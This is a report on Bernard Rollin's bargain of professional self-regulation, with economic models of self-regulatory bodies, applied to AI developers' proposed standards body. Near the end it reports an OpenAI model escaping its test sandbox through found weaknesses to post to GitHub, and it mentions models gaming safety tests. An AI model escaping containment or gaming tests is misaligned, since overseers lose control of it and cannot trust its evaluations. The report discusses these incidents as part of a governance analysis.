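# Rollin's bargain of professional self-regulation, and whether frontier AI developers could earn the same licence

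## What Rollin said society asks of a profession

In professional self-regulation, the members of an occupation, not the state, set the rules for their own work and punish those who break them. Doctors and lawyers are familiar examples. Strictly speaking, a profession is an occupation with specialised knowledge, controlled entry, a code of conduct and the power to discipline or expel its members. Its licence to self-regulate may be granted in law or only in practice. The American philosopher Bernard Rollin (1943–2021) argued that the public grants this licence because voters and lawmakers do not understand the work well enough to regulate it, so they leave the job to the people who do, on certain conditions. The question of whether to grant such a licence now arises for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, whose work few outsiders understand either.

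Rollin came to Colorado State University in 1969 to teach the history of philosophy. In a 2016 interview with PRIM&R, a US association for research ethics, he recalled that a professor of veterinary pathology asked him whether he could teach veterinary ethics. The subject had no book and was not yet a field. What vets called ethics at the time was mostly etiquette. According to the encyclopedia article *Veterinary Ethics*, the code of the American Veterinary Medical Association dealt with matters such as referrals and whether a vet could properly take a large insert in the Yellow Pages. Rollin asked instead whether a vet's first duty is to the animal or to its owner. He compared a vet who puts the animal first to a pediatrician and one who puts the owner first to a mechanic. He spent a year shadowing clinicians, who told him that most vets saw themselves as mechanics. He then developed a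 course with Harry Gorman, a former president of the veterinary association, and told dvm360, a veterinary magazine, that it was the world's first in veterinary ethics.

By 2013, when Rollin addressed the American Association of Equine Practitioners, the horse vets' professional body, he had been telling vets about public opinion for more than three decades. The *New York Times* had run a series of articles on horse welfare the year before. He told the association that the horse world had fallen behind what the public now expected, and that a profession in that position can lose its freedom.

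### The bargain and its parts

The passage is only a few sentences near the start of the lecture, printed as Rollin's *Equine Welfare as a Mainstream Phenomenon* (2013). He had already published it almost word for word in *Animal Rights as a Mainstream Phenomenon* (2011). He wrote it as a speech from society to the professions it cannot regulate: "you regulate yourselves the way we would regulate you if we understood". If they fail, society warns, "we will know", and it will regulate them "despite our lack of understanding".

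Those few lines contain five separate claims.

1. People outside a profession leave its members free to pursue the profession's aims.
2. They do so because they are ignorant of the work. Rollin does not appeal to any special virtue in doctors or vets.
3. In return, the members must govern themselves as outsiders would govern them if outsiders understood the work.
4. Outsiders will find out if the members fail.
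5. Outsiders will then write the rules themselves, still without understanding the work, and the rules may be bad ones.

Nobody signed such an agreement. Rollin was describing how he thought legislatures and voters behave, and warning his audience about it. He did not argue for the description at length.

The bargain also has an obvious weakness. Society gives a profession freedom because the public does not understand its work, but this makes it doubtful that the public would notice a failure, and Rollin does not explain in the passage how it could. The threat of regulation has a similar problem. Professions fear it because the regulators would be clumsy, but clumsy rules can hurt patients and clients as well as professionals.

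### Whose standard it is

Rollin asked professionals to apply their knowledge according to the public's values, which is more demanding than asking them to do good work by their own standards. When he raised the question of whose ethic should define animal welfare in law, he answered that it should be society's, "because society makes the laws".

He liked to illustrate this with an exchange from his time on the Pew Commission, a national panel on industrial farming. A representative of the pork producers told the panel that her colleagues were nervous, but would be less so if the commission based its recommendations on "sound science". Rollin replied that science could certainly tell them how to raise pigs in confinement. The commission was asking whether anyone ought to, and to that question, he said, science was not relevant. (In the 2011 article Rollin adds that she answered "huh".)

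Experts can easily fall into the confusion he had in mind. In a report from the early 1980s, US agricultural scientists equated an animal's welfare with its productivity. Rollin objected that productivity applies to a whole operation but welfare to each animal, so a farm can make good money from overcrowded cages in which every hen is badly off. For horses, he supposed, the equivalent measures would be race times and blue ribbons. Another example is furosemide, a drug given to racehorses that bleed from the lungs after exercise. Vets can study whether the drug reduces the bleeding, but expertise in drugs does not settle whether a horse that bleeds should be racing at all.

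The informed public in the formula is hypothetical, which makes the standard hard to apply. A poll of the actual public cannot show what an informed public would think, because most respondents have never seen the work, and a poll of the profession cannot either. Perhaps the closest substitute is to show the work to people who have no stake in it and see how they react. Rollin watched this happen when other members of the Pew Commission first saw sow stalls, the narrow crates in which farms confine breeding pigs. Many were in tears and all were outraged.

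Rollin told PRIM&R that he had used the idea himself at Colorado State. Veterinary students there were operating on the same dogs several times and giving them no aftercare. Rollin complained, the administration formed a committee, and he told its members that the general public would not be pleased to find out. Within six months the school had changed its policy, and from then on staff killed each dog while it was still under anaesthetic. By Rollin's standards this was an improvement, but a policy that meets the public's informed wish can still include a good deal that some of the public would dislike.

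Society's standard also changes over time. For most of history, Rollin argued, laws against deliberate cruelty were enough, because a farmer did well only if the animals did well. Industrial farming and laboratory research then produced suffering on a large scale without cruel intent, and people began to want laws that dealt with it. A profession whose members only avoid cruelty would no longer meet the standard.

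### The drug ban that Congress did not pass

Rollin's one explicit example of the bargain concerns extra-label drug use, which means using an approved drug in a way its label does not list, such as in another species. He told the horse vets that, some years before, Congress was worried about excessive antibiotics in animal feed and had concluded that vets were a major source of the problem. Congress was about to ban extra-label use by vets, and he said the ban "would have killed veterinary medicine as we know it". After extensive efforts to educate legislators, the ban did not become law.

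Rollin remembered a narrowly avoided ban on extra-label drug use, which does not fit the legal record very well. According to the AASV, the association of US swine vets, federal law did not permit extra-label drug use in animals before 1994. That year, Congress passed the Animal Medicinal Drug Use Clarification Act. *The Ins and Outs of Extra-Label Drug Use in Animals*, published by the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that the Act made it legal for vets to use approved human and animal drugs in this way, with certain restrictions.

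He gave no date and named no bill, and someone may well have proposed a ban before 1994. But the statute did not then allow extra-label use, so if vets relied on it as heavily as he said, the authorities must mostly have tolerated it. The 1994 Act turned that tolerance into a written licence with conditions. Gillian Comyn, an FDA compliance officer whose 2003 article was reprinted in The Horse, described extra-label use as "privileges" that vets could safeguard by following the Act and educating their clients.

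This is recognisably Rollin's exchange of freedom for good conduct. But Congress and the FDA wrote the conditions, even though outsiders supposedly could not understand the work well enough to regulate it. The permission also excludes drugs mixed into feed, where the worry began, according to Rollin.

The example is also weak because Rollin reports that somebody changed the legislators' minds, but not that any vet changed how he or she used antibiotics. His story could describe a profession that kept its freedom by explaining its work or one that kept it by lobbying, and only explaining is relevant to the bargain.

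A little later in the lecture, Rollin gives a better illustration of the threat, although he uses it to make a different point. Colorado's Division of Wildlife had recommended ending the spring bear hunt because hunters were liable to shoot nursing mothers and leave the cubs to starve. The state's politically appointed Wildlife Commission did not act. Voters then ended the hunt by referendum, with 70 percent in favour by Rollin's figure. Rollin noted in 2011 that wildlife managers have since worried in academic journals about "management by referendum". The commission was not a profession, but the case follows the sequence he described, in which the people in charge fail to act, and the public notices and takes the decision away from them by crude means.

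### The laboratory-animal laws of 1985

In animal research the public went further, and Rollin helped. Until the 1980s American scientists could do almost anything to animals during an experiment. According to a history from the National Academies, Congress passed the federal Laboratory Animal Welfare Act of 1966 primarily to protect pet owners, when the public was concerned that thieves were selling stolen pets to laboratories. The law covered matters such as transport, sale and housing. Rollin (2006), in *The regulation of animal research and the emergence of animal ethics*, called it a very minimal and in many ways incoherent attempt at regulation. By his account it set no limits on what a researcher could do to an animal and did not require pain relief.

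Rollin, Gorman and the university's new laboratory-animal director spent ten years drafting what became two federal laws. Rollin (2007), in *Animal Research*, identifies them as the Health Research Extension Act of 1985 and an animal-welfare amendment to the Food Security Act of the same year. Activists who wanted to abolish animal research opposed the drafts, as did much of the research community, which wanted no constraints. In 1984 the Foundation for Biomedical Research, a non-profit group in Washington, released a film called *Will I Be All Right, Doctor?* A frightened child asks the question before surgery, and the doctor says yes, provided that extremists let scientists continue testing on animals. Rollin attended the premiere with an audience of laboratory-animal vets. The only comment came from someone in the audience who was ashamed to be associated with the film.

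Researchers told Congress that they already controlled their animals' pain, and Congress told Rollin to prove that they did not. He searched the literature in 1982 and found two papers on pain relief in animals, neither of them about laboratory animals. One amounted to a statement that there ought to be pain control, and the other was a one-page description of the little that was known. By Rollin's account this convinced Congress, and the laws required researchers to control pain and distress. When he repeated the search some thirty years later, he found about 12,000 papers. Some of that growth would surely have happened without the laws, because scientific publishing as a whole expanded, but the existence of only two papers in 1982 is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that they were already controlling pain.

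These events broadly match the bargain. Scientists had freedom, used it in ways most people would not have accepted had they seen them, and lost part of it. The details differ from the bargain in ways that matter later in this report.

The public needed help to notice the problem. A student persuaded Rollin to go and look at the dogs, and Rollin happened to be a philosopher with access to a veterinary school and a decade to spend on the issue. One of the drafters of the laws had managed the animals in the US military's aerospace programme, and another ran a laboratory-animal unit, so the result was not the uninformed regulation that the formula threatens. The laws were also milder than they might have been. Congress dropped a requirement in the early drafts that housing suit the nature of every research animal, and Rollin judged the 1985 standards still inadequate in many ways.

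Research institutions also kept some of the work of regulating. According to the National Academies' *How Do Laws and Regulations Govern the Use and Care of Animals?*, those with Public Health Service funding must file a letter of assurance that they are meeting the standards. This leaves much of the daily checking to the institutions themselves. Most of the account of how the laws came about is from Rollin, who was an advocate in the process, so his view of who convinced whom deserves some caution.

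### From farmers to AI developers

Rollin lists "medicine, law, or agriculture" as professions, but agriculture is not one on the strict definition. *Same same but different*, an article on medical ethics that draws on the sociologist Eliot Freidson, ties self-regulation to organisations that control training, certification and practice, using powers that the community has given them. Farmers have no such organisation, so nobody can strike a farmer off. Progressive Dairy's *Could dairy production become a profession* starts from the idea that we regulate "industries" but trust "professions" to regulate themselves. It argues that dairy farming can and should become a profession, which implies that it is not one yet.

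So Rollin used the word "profession" loosely, and he may not have minded. The abstract of the 2011 article warns "businesses and professions" that they risk their autonomy if they lose touch with social ethics. On his usage a company can already be a party to the bargain, whereas on the strict usage it would first have to join a body that can admit, train and expel people.

The difference matters for frontier AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies already regulate themselves to a degree. Each has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of risk. But a framework binds only the company that wrote it, whereas a profession has authority over all its members.

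To earn the licence on Rollin's terms, a developer would have to adopt the rules that people outside the company would insist on if they understood the models as well as its engineers do. Good engineering alone would not be enough. Engineers may be best placed to estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but how much of that risk to accept, and in exchange for what, is the kind of question Rollin put to the pork producers.

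People disagree about whether frontier AI developers could earn a licence to self-regulate on those terms, and about who would hold it. Some would give it to a standards body run by the developers. Others would put such a body under a government supervisor, or license individual engineers instead of companies. Still others would grant no licence and have the state write and enforce the rules.

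## The conditions under which the bargain holds

Rollin's bargain gives a profession one reason to regulate itself honestly: outsiders will otherwise take away its freedom. The strength of that reason depends on circumstances Rollin did not spell out. Five conditions follow fairly directly from the terms of the bargain.

The group has to know more than the state about the work. If officials understood it equally well, the public would have little reason to leave the rules to people with a stake in them. It also matters what the group knows more about. In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1963) pointed out that buyers nearly always know less than sellers about how a product is made, but that this seldom hurts them because they can judge what it will do for them about as well as the seller can. Patients lack this ability with medical treatments.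 Arrow added that people act on the knowledge gap they believe exists, and he suspected that doctors had once known little more than their patients. An occupation could therefore win autonomy on a reputation for knowledge it does not have. A state may also delegate for reasons unrelated to expertise. *Allocating Law-Making Powers*, an economic analysis, concludes that self-regulation does relatively better as politics becomes more populist or polarised.

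The group also has to be able to control its members. The public deals with the profession as a whole, so it has little reason to trust the profession's promise if any member can break it without penalty.

Failures have to become visible to outsiders. A clean record is poor evidence that there are none. As the economist Javier Núñez Errázuriz (2000) observed in *A Repeated Game of Self Regulation*, when nobody exposes fraud, it is unclear whether there is any. Professions may also concentrate on what outsiders can see. In the encyclopedia survey *Self-Regulation*, the legal scholar Anthony Ogus (1997) reports Barry Weingast's argument that self-regulating bodies tend to improve the observable features of a service and make it look uniform.

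The threat to take back the profession's autonomy has to be credible. Lawmakers must be willing and able to carry it out, and the professionals must believe that they are.

Finally, autonomy has to be worth more to the group than whatever it gains by being lax. How much more depends on how likely outsiders are to notice and act, and on how far ahead the group looks.

### A simple model

A small model makes the last three conditions more exact. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

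Suppose autonomy is worth *a* to a group each year. If the group is lax, it gains a further *g* that year, perhaps in saved effort or extra sales, but outsiders may notice and end its autonomy for good, with probability *s*. This probability combines visibility and credibility, so if outsiders notice one lapse in five and act on half of those, *s* is 0.1. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, measures the group's patience. At *d* = 0.95, the group values 100 next year as much as 95 today.

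Autonomy from next year onwards is worth *da* + *d*²*a* + *d*³*a* and so on, which adds up to *da*/(1 − *d*). A year of laxity brings in *g* and puts that whole sum at risk with probability *s*. Honest self-regulation therefore pays when

*g* ≤ *s* × *da*/(1 − *d*), or equivalently *g*/*a* ≤ *ds*/(1 − *d*).

A group that is always lax expects to collect (*a* + *g*)/(1 − *d*(1 − *s*)) before it loses its autonomy, while an honest group collects *a*/(1 − *d*). The honest group's total is at least as large exactly when the same inequality holds.

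The right-hand side of the inequality is the largest temptation the group will resist, as a multiple of what autonomy is worth to it each year. It varies a great deal:

| | Chance of loss *s* = 0.1 | Chance of loss *s* = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient group, *d* = 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.57 |
| Impatient group, *d* = 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.045 |

A patient group that runs a 10 percent risk each year stays honest even if laxity would bring in nearly twice the yearly value of its autonomy. An impatient group with a 3 percent risk becomes lax for a gain of more than 4.5 percent of that value. Most of the difference comes from patience. Lowering *d* from 0.95 to 0.6 divides the ceiling by almost thirteen, whereas lowering *s* from 0.1 to 0.03 divides it by a little over three. Members who are not short-sighted may still have a low *d*, because they have good reason to think that they will be out of business in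 a few years or that the state will regulate them soon whatever they do.

Núñez Errázuriz's model contains a more general version of this inequality. In his model, a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-run or industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, decides how closely to watch for fraud. Customers see only whether a fraud is exposed, and they take their business elsewhere if one is. The formula above is the special case in which an honest group never has a scandal. Real groups do have scandals, because even a vigilant SRO has some bad members. If an honest group still faces a 2 percent chance each year of losing its autonomy, the ceiling in the first case falls from 1.9 to about 1.1, because honesty does less to protect that autonomy.

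Two of his other results are problems for the bargain. First, once an SRO has found a fraud, it always does better to cover it up and hope that the news does not leak. A public that treats every disciplinary case as proof of failure thus gives the profession a reason to hide its cases, so visibility depends partly on how outsiders respond to what a profession admits. Second, meeting the inequality does not guarantee good conduct. If customers already expect little vigilance, the SRO has no good reputation to protect, so it rationally provides no more than they expect.

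### Why a group needs discipline

So far, the model treats the profession as a single person. In practice, one member can take the whole gain from a lapse while all members share the loss.

In the first case, with autonomy worth 100 a year to a group of five equal members, the group loses from any lapse that brings in less than 190. But each member's share of the autonomy is worth only 20 a year, so a member acting alone will lapse for any gain above 38. A member who lapses for a gain of 50 expects to lose 38 and come out 12 ahead, while the other four expect to lose 152 between them. With a hundred members, the threshold drops from 38 to 1.9.

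Discipline can remove the member's profit from a lapse. An expected penalty of 12 would be enough, so a group that catches one lapse in four needs a fine of 48. A profession that can suspend or expel people can usually threaten a much larger loss than that. A club that anyone can leave without losing anything may not be able to collect the fine.

Whether members will set up such a system depends on its cost. *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation* (Gehrig and Jost, 1995) found that suppliers can have an interest in enforcing quality standards on themselves, but this interest weakens as monitoring gets more expensive and as the number of members grows. *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation* (Evans and Guinnane, 2005) modelled producers so small that no customer returns to the same one. In that model, each producer chooses low quality if high quality costs anything, and all are worse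 off than if they had appointed a common auditor.

A common auditor works only if the members are fairly alike. In the same model, the auditor cannot commit to a standard in advance and is tempted to be lenient with the members for whom quality is most expensive. Customers foresee this, so they do not trust a shared standard when the members' costs differ widely. Evans and Guinnane had in mind the credit cooperatives of nineteenth-century Germany, small banks that belonged to rival associations. Hermann Schulze-Delitzsch's mainly urban association complained that bad news about Friedrich-Wilhelm Raiffeisen's rural cooperatives damaged its own, and it campaigned for compulsory audits. An 1889 law required an audit every two years, in most cases by private auditing associations. Each side still complained that the other's standards were too low.

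### Harm that the threat cannot reach

The inequality doesn't measure the harm that laxity does to patients, clients or bystanders. At *s* = 0.1 a lax group keeps its autonomy for ten years on average, and at *s* = 0.03 for about 33. The public may be able to tolerate that if the harm is small, steady overcharges, which courts can order the group to repay, but not if it is a large number of deaths.

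The punishment is also limited, because the most a group can lose is the future value of its autonomy, which is 19 times *a* for the patient group and 1.5 times *a* for the impatient one. Harm beyond that amount does not affect the group's calculation. A group could stay honest about small matters, where the gains from laxity are small, and still accept a remote chance of a disaster whose harm to the public is a thousand times the value of that autonomy. Withdrawing the licence afterwards would punish the group but would not undo the harm.

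Visibility is also weaker when disasters are rare. Arrow noted that people learn about most goods from their own or others' experience, but that severe illness gives them too few trials to learn from. The same is true of a disaster that happens once in a century, because careless and careful groups have the same record for most of that time. The legal scholar Peter Cane, whom Ogus cites, thought that the potential for abuse could become intolerable where a group's rules affect third parties. Third parties to a disaster have not chosen to deal with the group.

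The model simplifies in other ways that matter less. It treats laxity and punishment as all or nothing, although a profession can be more or less lax and lawmakers can take away only part of its freedom. It also treats *s* as fixed, although a group can influence it by hiding its failures or lobbying.

### Strict at the door, lenient inside

Economists have mostly asked a different question, which is what rules a group will choose once it has the power to choose them.

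Arrow gave the sympathetic answer. He argued that uncertainty made doctors behave differently from ordinary sellers. They hardly advertised or competed openly on price, and people expected them to give advice without regard to their own income. With ideal insurance, patients would pay by results and would not need to care how much the doctor knew. No such insurance exists, so patients have to trust doctors and leave most decisions to them, and doctors in return owe them the best practice of the day. Arrow regarded this obligation as part of what a doctor sells, though the buyer cannot properly inspect it. Entry requirements reduce the patient's uncertainty a little further.

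He admitted that licensing restricts supply and raises prices, and that doctors already in practice benefit. But he did not think doctors could have obtained licensing alone. The public pressure behind it, he wrote, "must come from deeper causes". He called this explanation perhaps naive, but preferred it to the idea that doctors were acting as a monopoly to raise their incomes. A footnote records an objection from another economist, Reuben Kessel, that licensing guarantees only a doctor's training, not continued good performance as medical technology changes.

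Hayne Leland (1979) studied markets in which buyers cannot tell good quality from bad. Because buyers will pay only for average quality, the better sellers tend to leave and quality falls. Leland showed that a minimum standard improves matters in a number of cases, but that a profession setting its own standard will probably set it too high. A standard can be too high if it excludes cheaper practitioners whom many customers would have been happy to use. According to Ogus, *The self-regulating profession* (Shaked and Sutton, 1981) demonstrated formally that a profession's own rules can keep out competitors and so bring existing members extra income, which economists call rent. Bans on advertising can have a similar effect, because they make it harder to compare prices.

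Berk and van Binsbergen (2019), in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, argued that customers can be worse off even when regulation removes people who do not deliver what they sell. The remaining sellers face less competition, and under the paper's assumptions the resulting higher prices outweigh the better quality. Producers always gain. This result comes from a model in which skill is scarce, and it would not reassure a patient whose surgeon lacked the skill they claimed to have.

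Enforcement looks different from entry. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) that polices fraud on behalf of its members, such as brokers, and finds that it investigates less often than customers would choose. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) explains the mechanism. A broker invests for a client who cannot see how well the investment did, so the broker can report a poor result and pocket the difference. Frequent investigations and fines would keep the broker honest at little cost to the client, but if investigations are rare, the client has to offer a large success fee to make honesty worthwhile. Brokers therefore earn more under a lax SRO even if none of them cheats.

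Leland expected standards that are too high, and DeMarzo and colleagues expected enforcement that is too weak. The same body can have both problems, because high entry standards burden applicants while weak enforcement benefits existing members. In *The Medical Profession and Self-Regulation*, Sylvia and Richard Cruess (2005) describe something close to this pattern in medicine, although they are doctors who defend the profession's autonomy. They judge that it has done well at accrediting medical schools and at licensing and certifying doctors. Its documented weaknesses are in keeping practising doctors competent, acting against bad ones and controlling conflicts of interest. Self-interest could explain this pattern, but it is also easier to set an examination than to monitor thousands of doctors over forty-year careers.

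### What the threat of regulation adds

In the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, the prospect of government enforcement makes the SRO stricter. It investigates just enough to keep the government out. Van Koten and Ortmann tested this in Prague in 2011 with 168 participants, who played either an SRO or a government over ten rounds.

In the main version, the SRO and the government could each choose not to investigate, or to investigate at a low rate (32 percent) or a high rate (67 percent). The SRO chose first. If the government stayed out, the SRO would earn the most, 17 points, from the low rate. But if the SRO chose the low rate, the government did best to add its own investigations, which cut the SRO's earnings to 10. If the SRO chose the high rate, the government did best to stay out, and the SRO earned 11. The threat of government investigations should therefore have pushed SROs to the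 high rate, although they would gain only one point by choosing it.

By the last rounds, 50 to 60 percent of pairs made the choices that theory predicted, compared with the 11 percent expected from random play. Participants in the government's role almost always gave the best reply by the end. Those playing the SRO, who had to think a step ahead, did worse. Van Koten and Ortmann conclude that the theory holds up, which seems fair for the conditions they tested. But they showed both sides the payoffs, let the government see exactly what the SRO had chosen, and paid participants in the government's role according to how well clients did. They therefore assumed that failures are visible and that the government wants to act on them, and tested whether people respond sensibly when both are true.

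The theory also has an uncomfortable implication for Rollin's standard, under which professionals should do what an informed public would demand. An SRO that only wants to keep the government out needs to do no more than the actual government would, and a less informed government would do less. The model represents ignorance as a higher cost per investigation. In Van Koten and Ortmann's figures for one set of investments, the rate the government would choose on its own falls from 94 percent to 89 and then 85 as its cost per investigation rises from 20 to 40 and then 55. The drop is small, but it shows that the ignorance that justifies delegation also lowers the standard a self-interested group must meet.

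Rollin could answer that ignorance makes government intervention more painful as well as less thorough. This is also true in the model, where expensive investigations hurt the SRO by driving away clients. Which effect is larger will depend on the occupation.

An SRO can even make customers worse off by investigating its members. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, a later paper by DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), found that formal SRO investigations can displace the ordinary penalty of a damaged reputation, which benefits members and harms their customers.

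### Social contract or market control

James Robinson, a Berkeley economist quoted by the libertarian Cato Institute, thought it ironic that Arrow's article made the case for trusting doctors just before a largely successful attack on that trust. Sociologists were prominent in the attack, and they and the profession's defenders disagree about whether there was ever a bargain at all.

Cruess and Cruess believe that there was such a bargain, and they call it a social contract. It is the same bargain as Rollin's, but they make explicit what doctors receive. Doctors promise altruistic service, competence, integrity and attention to social problems. In return, society gives them autonomy, status, money and the privilege of self-regulation, and it can change the terms if they disappoint it. The contract is unwritten, but Cruess and Cruess consider its basic elements stable since the mid-nineteenth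 century.

Eliot Freidson later reached a similar position. His *Professional Dominance* (1970) was one of the critical works, but by 2001 he was defending professionalism as a "third logic" beside the market and bureaucracy. According to *Same same but different*, he held that people with specialised knowledge do good work partly for their own satisfaction, provided that they control the work, and that this control requires a monopoly. Freidson thus accepted the critics' main factual claim and disputed only whether it was an objection.

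Magali Sarfatti Larson set out the general form of the critical account in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977). She described professionalisation as a project in which an occupation gains control of a market and so turns scarce knowledge into income and social standing. Paul Starr's *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* traced how American doctors converted their authority over patients into economic and political power. On this view, doctors won self-regulation by organising and campaigning, helped by their talk of service, and the public got nothing agreed in return. Veterinary history also has both versions. Scholz and Trede (2023), in *Veterinary professional identity*, contrast the steady advance that vets tend to describe from within with other accounts of a struggle for recognition, status and reward.

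Evans and Guinnane point out that producers' earnings have historically risen after the introduction of licensing. One would expect this if licensing restricts competition, but also if it makes customers more willing to buy, so higher earnings are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

Defenders of the contract can say that a monopoly needs the continuing consent of people who could end it. Ogus reports a related argument by Robert Dingwall and Paul Fenn, who doubted that rent-seeking could explain why restrictions on entry last so long, since pressure from those shut out should build up. Critics can reasonably answer that the costs are spread across a great many customers, who find it hard to work out what they are losing and harder to organise, and that these costs never appear in the government's accounts. Cruess and Cruess also concede a good deal when they write that doctors,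 through their associations, "convinced society" that they deserved trust, and they agree that many criticisms of medicine's record proved accurate.

Even if Larson and Starr are right about where autonomy came from, the bargain might still work. A profession's income from its protected market is part of *a*, the value it would lose by misbehaving. Customers pay higher prices, but those prices give the profession more to lose. In the patient case above, raising *a* from 100 to 150 raises the largest temptation the group will resist from 190 to 285.

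The critics' best reply is that a richer profession can also afford more lobbying. If it uses some of the extra income to halve the chance that lawmakers ever punish it, from 0.1 to 0.05, the ceiling drops to about 142, which is lower than before the profession had the extra income.

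## The case for a standards body run by the developers

The quickest way for frontier AI developers to regulate themselves would be to set up their own self-regulatory organisation (SRO), pay for it and agree to follow its rules. Unlike the companies' separate safety frameworks, those rules would apply to every member, and the SRO could penalise any member that broke them.

The first argument for a standards body run by the developers is that they have the resources to test frontier models. Finding out whether a model can help someone plan a cyberattack, for example, takes a lot of computing power and a good understanding of how such models behave. The US government has struggled even to staff its testing office, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about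 three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. A government that avoids hiring from the developers excludes many of the people who understand the models best, whereas an industry body could recruit them freely.

A private body can also start sooner. By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills to create a federal regulator for advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but it was still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Companies can begin as soon as they agree, and they can replace an outdated test without waiting for a legislature.

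Shared rules also make it easier for a company to be cautious. A company that delays a model for another month of testing may lose customers to a rival that releases at once. If every competitor has to run the same tests and all of them keep to the rules, none falls behind by testing. It helps that only a handful of companies train frontier models, since Gehrig and Jost found that small groups have more interest in policing themselves.

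### The Hassabis proposal

In the best-known plan of this kind, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the SRO that oversees US brokerage firms under federal supervision. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need world-class technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale testing. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for anyone to download.

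The body would cover "Frontier-class" models, meaning those that scored above certain thresholds on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) that it chose. It would encourage the developers of these models to publish technical details, protect their computers, vet key staff and pay for safety research.

The body would test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological attacks, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deception or attempts to get round safety restrictions. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help where national security was involved. Hassabis wanted the body to update the tests perhaps every quarter, at first in consultation with the developers. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret from the companies, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it safer.

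At first, developers would voluntarily share each model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, formal rules "could quickly follow", and a frontier model would have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis added that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the developers if the situation became serious enough.

Hassabis's phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before release would comply. Kahn reported the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule. Hassabis also does not specify who would decide that the tests had proved effective, or by what date. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, with independent audits of whether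 companies met the standards.

A review before release would also come too late for some dangers. Kahn describes an OpenAI model that had instructions to post a result on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI was running it in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, then used them to get out and post the result. It was still in internal testing, so a rule about releases would not have applied.

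By Rollin's standard, the biggest gap is that Hassabis does not mention any board seats for the general public. The board would have seats for experts and open-source developers, and it would set the pass mark, which determines how much risk the public has to accept.

Other technology executives mostly liked the plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Sacks may therefore have wanted the body as an alternative to binding rules, while Hassabis may have wanted it as the first step towards them.

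### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year. The other two leading developers had asked for different things. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, and Altman wanted a US-led international forum to certify companies and countries.

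For a while the White House seemed willing to take part. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an SRO under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李, in a Chinese account, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before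 it got more involved.

The three companies were already talking by then, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, published on 13 September. Two days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea that began with Hassabis's proposal. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, cited people familiar with the plan and reported that the companies now intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

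李 gives the fullest description of what SAFA would do. It would support third-party testing of models before deployment, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement those resources, but nobody had settled how the two organisations would divide the work.

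The industry already has a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023, also to work on safety and common standards. The companies want SAFA to have more power than the Forum to enforce its standards, and perhaps a direct role in testing. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another organisation.

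That doubt is reasonable while SAFA's powers remain vague. As Stan noted, the plan's backers have not set out how SAFA would enforce anything. A member could leave instead of paying a fine unless large customers or insurers required membership, which SAFA would first have to persuade them to do. Without the government, the plan also loses its second stage, because a private body has no authority to bar a model that fails its tests from the US market.

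As of early December 2026, SAFA still appears to be a plan. The companies' target runs into 2027, and in September the working group was still discussing who might lead it. The group was considering former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, among others, but had not yet approached everyone on its list.

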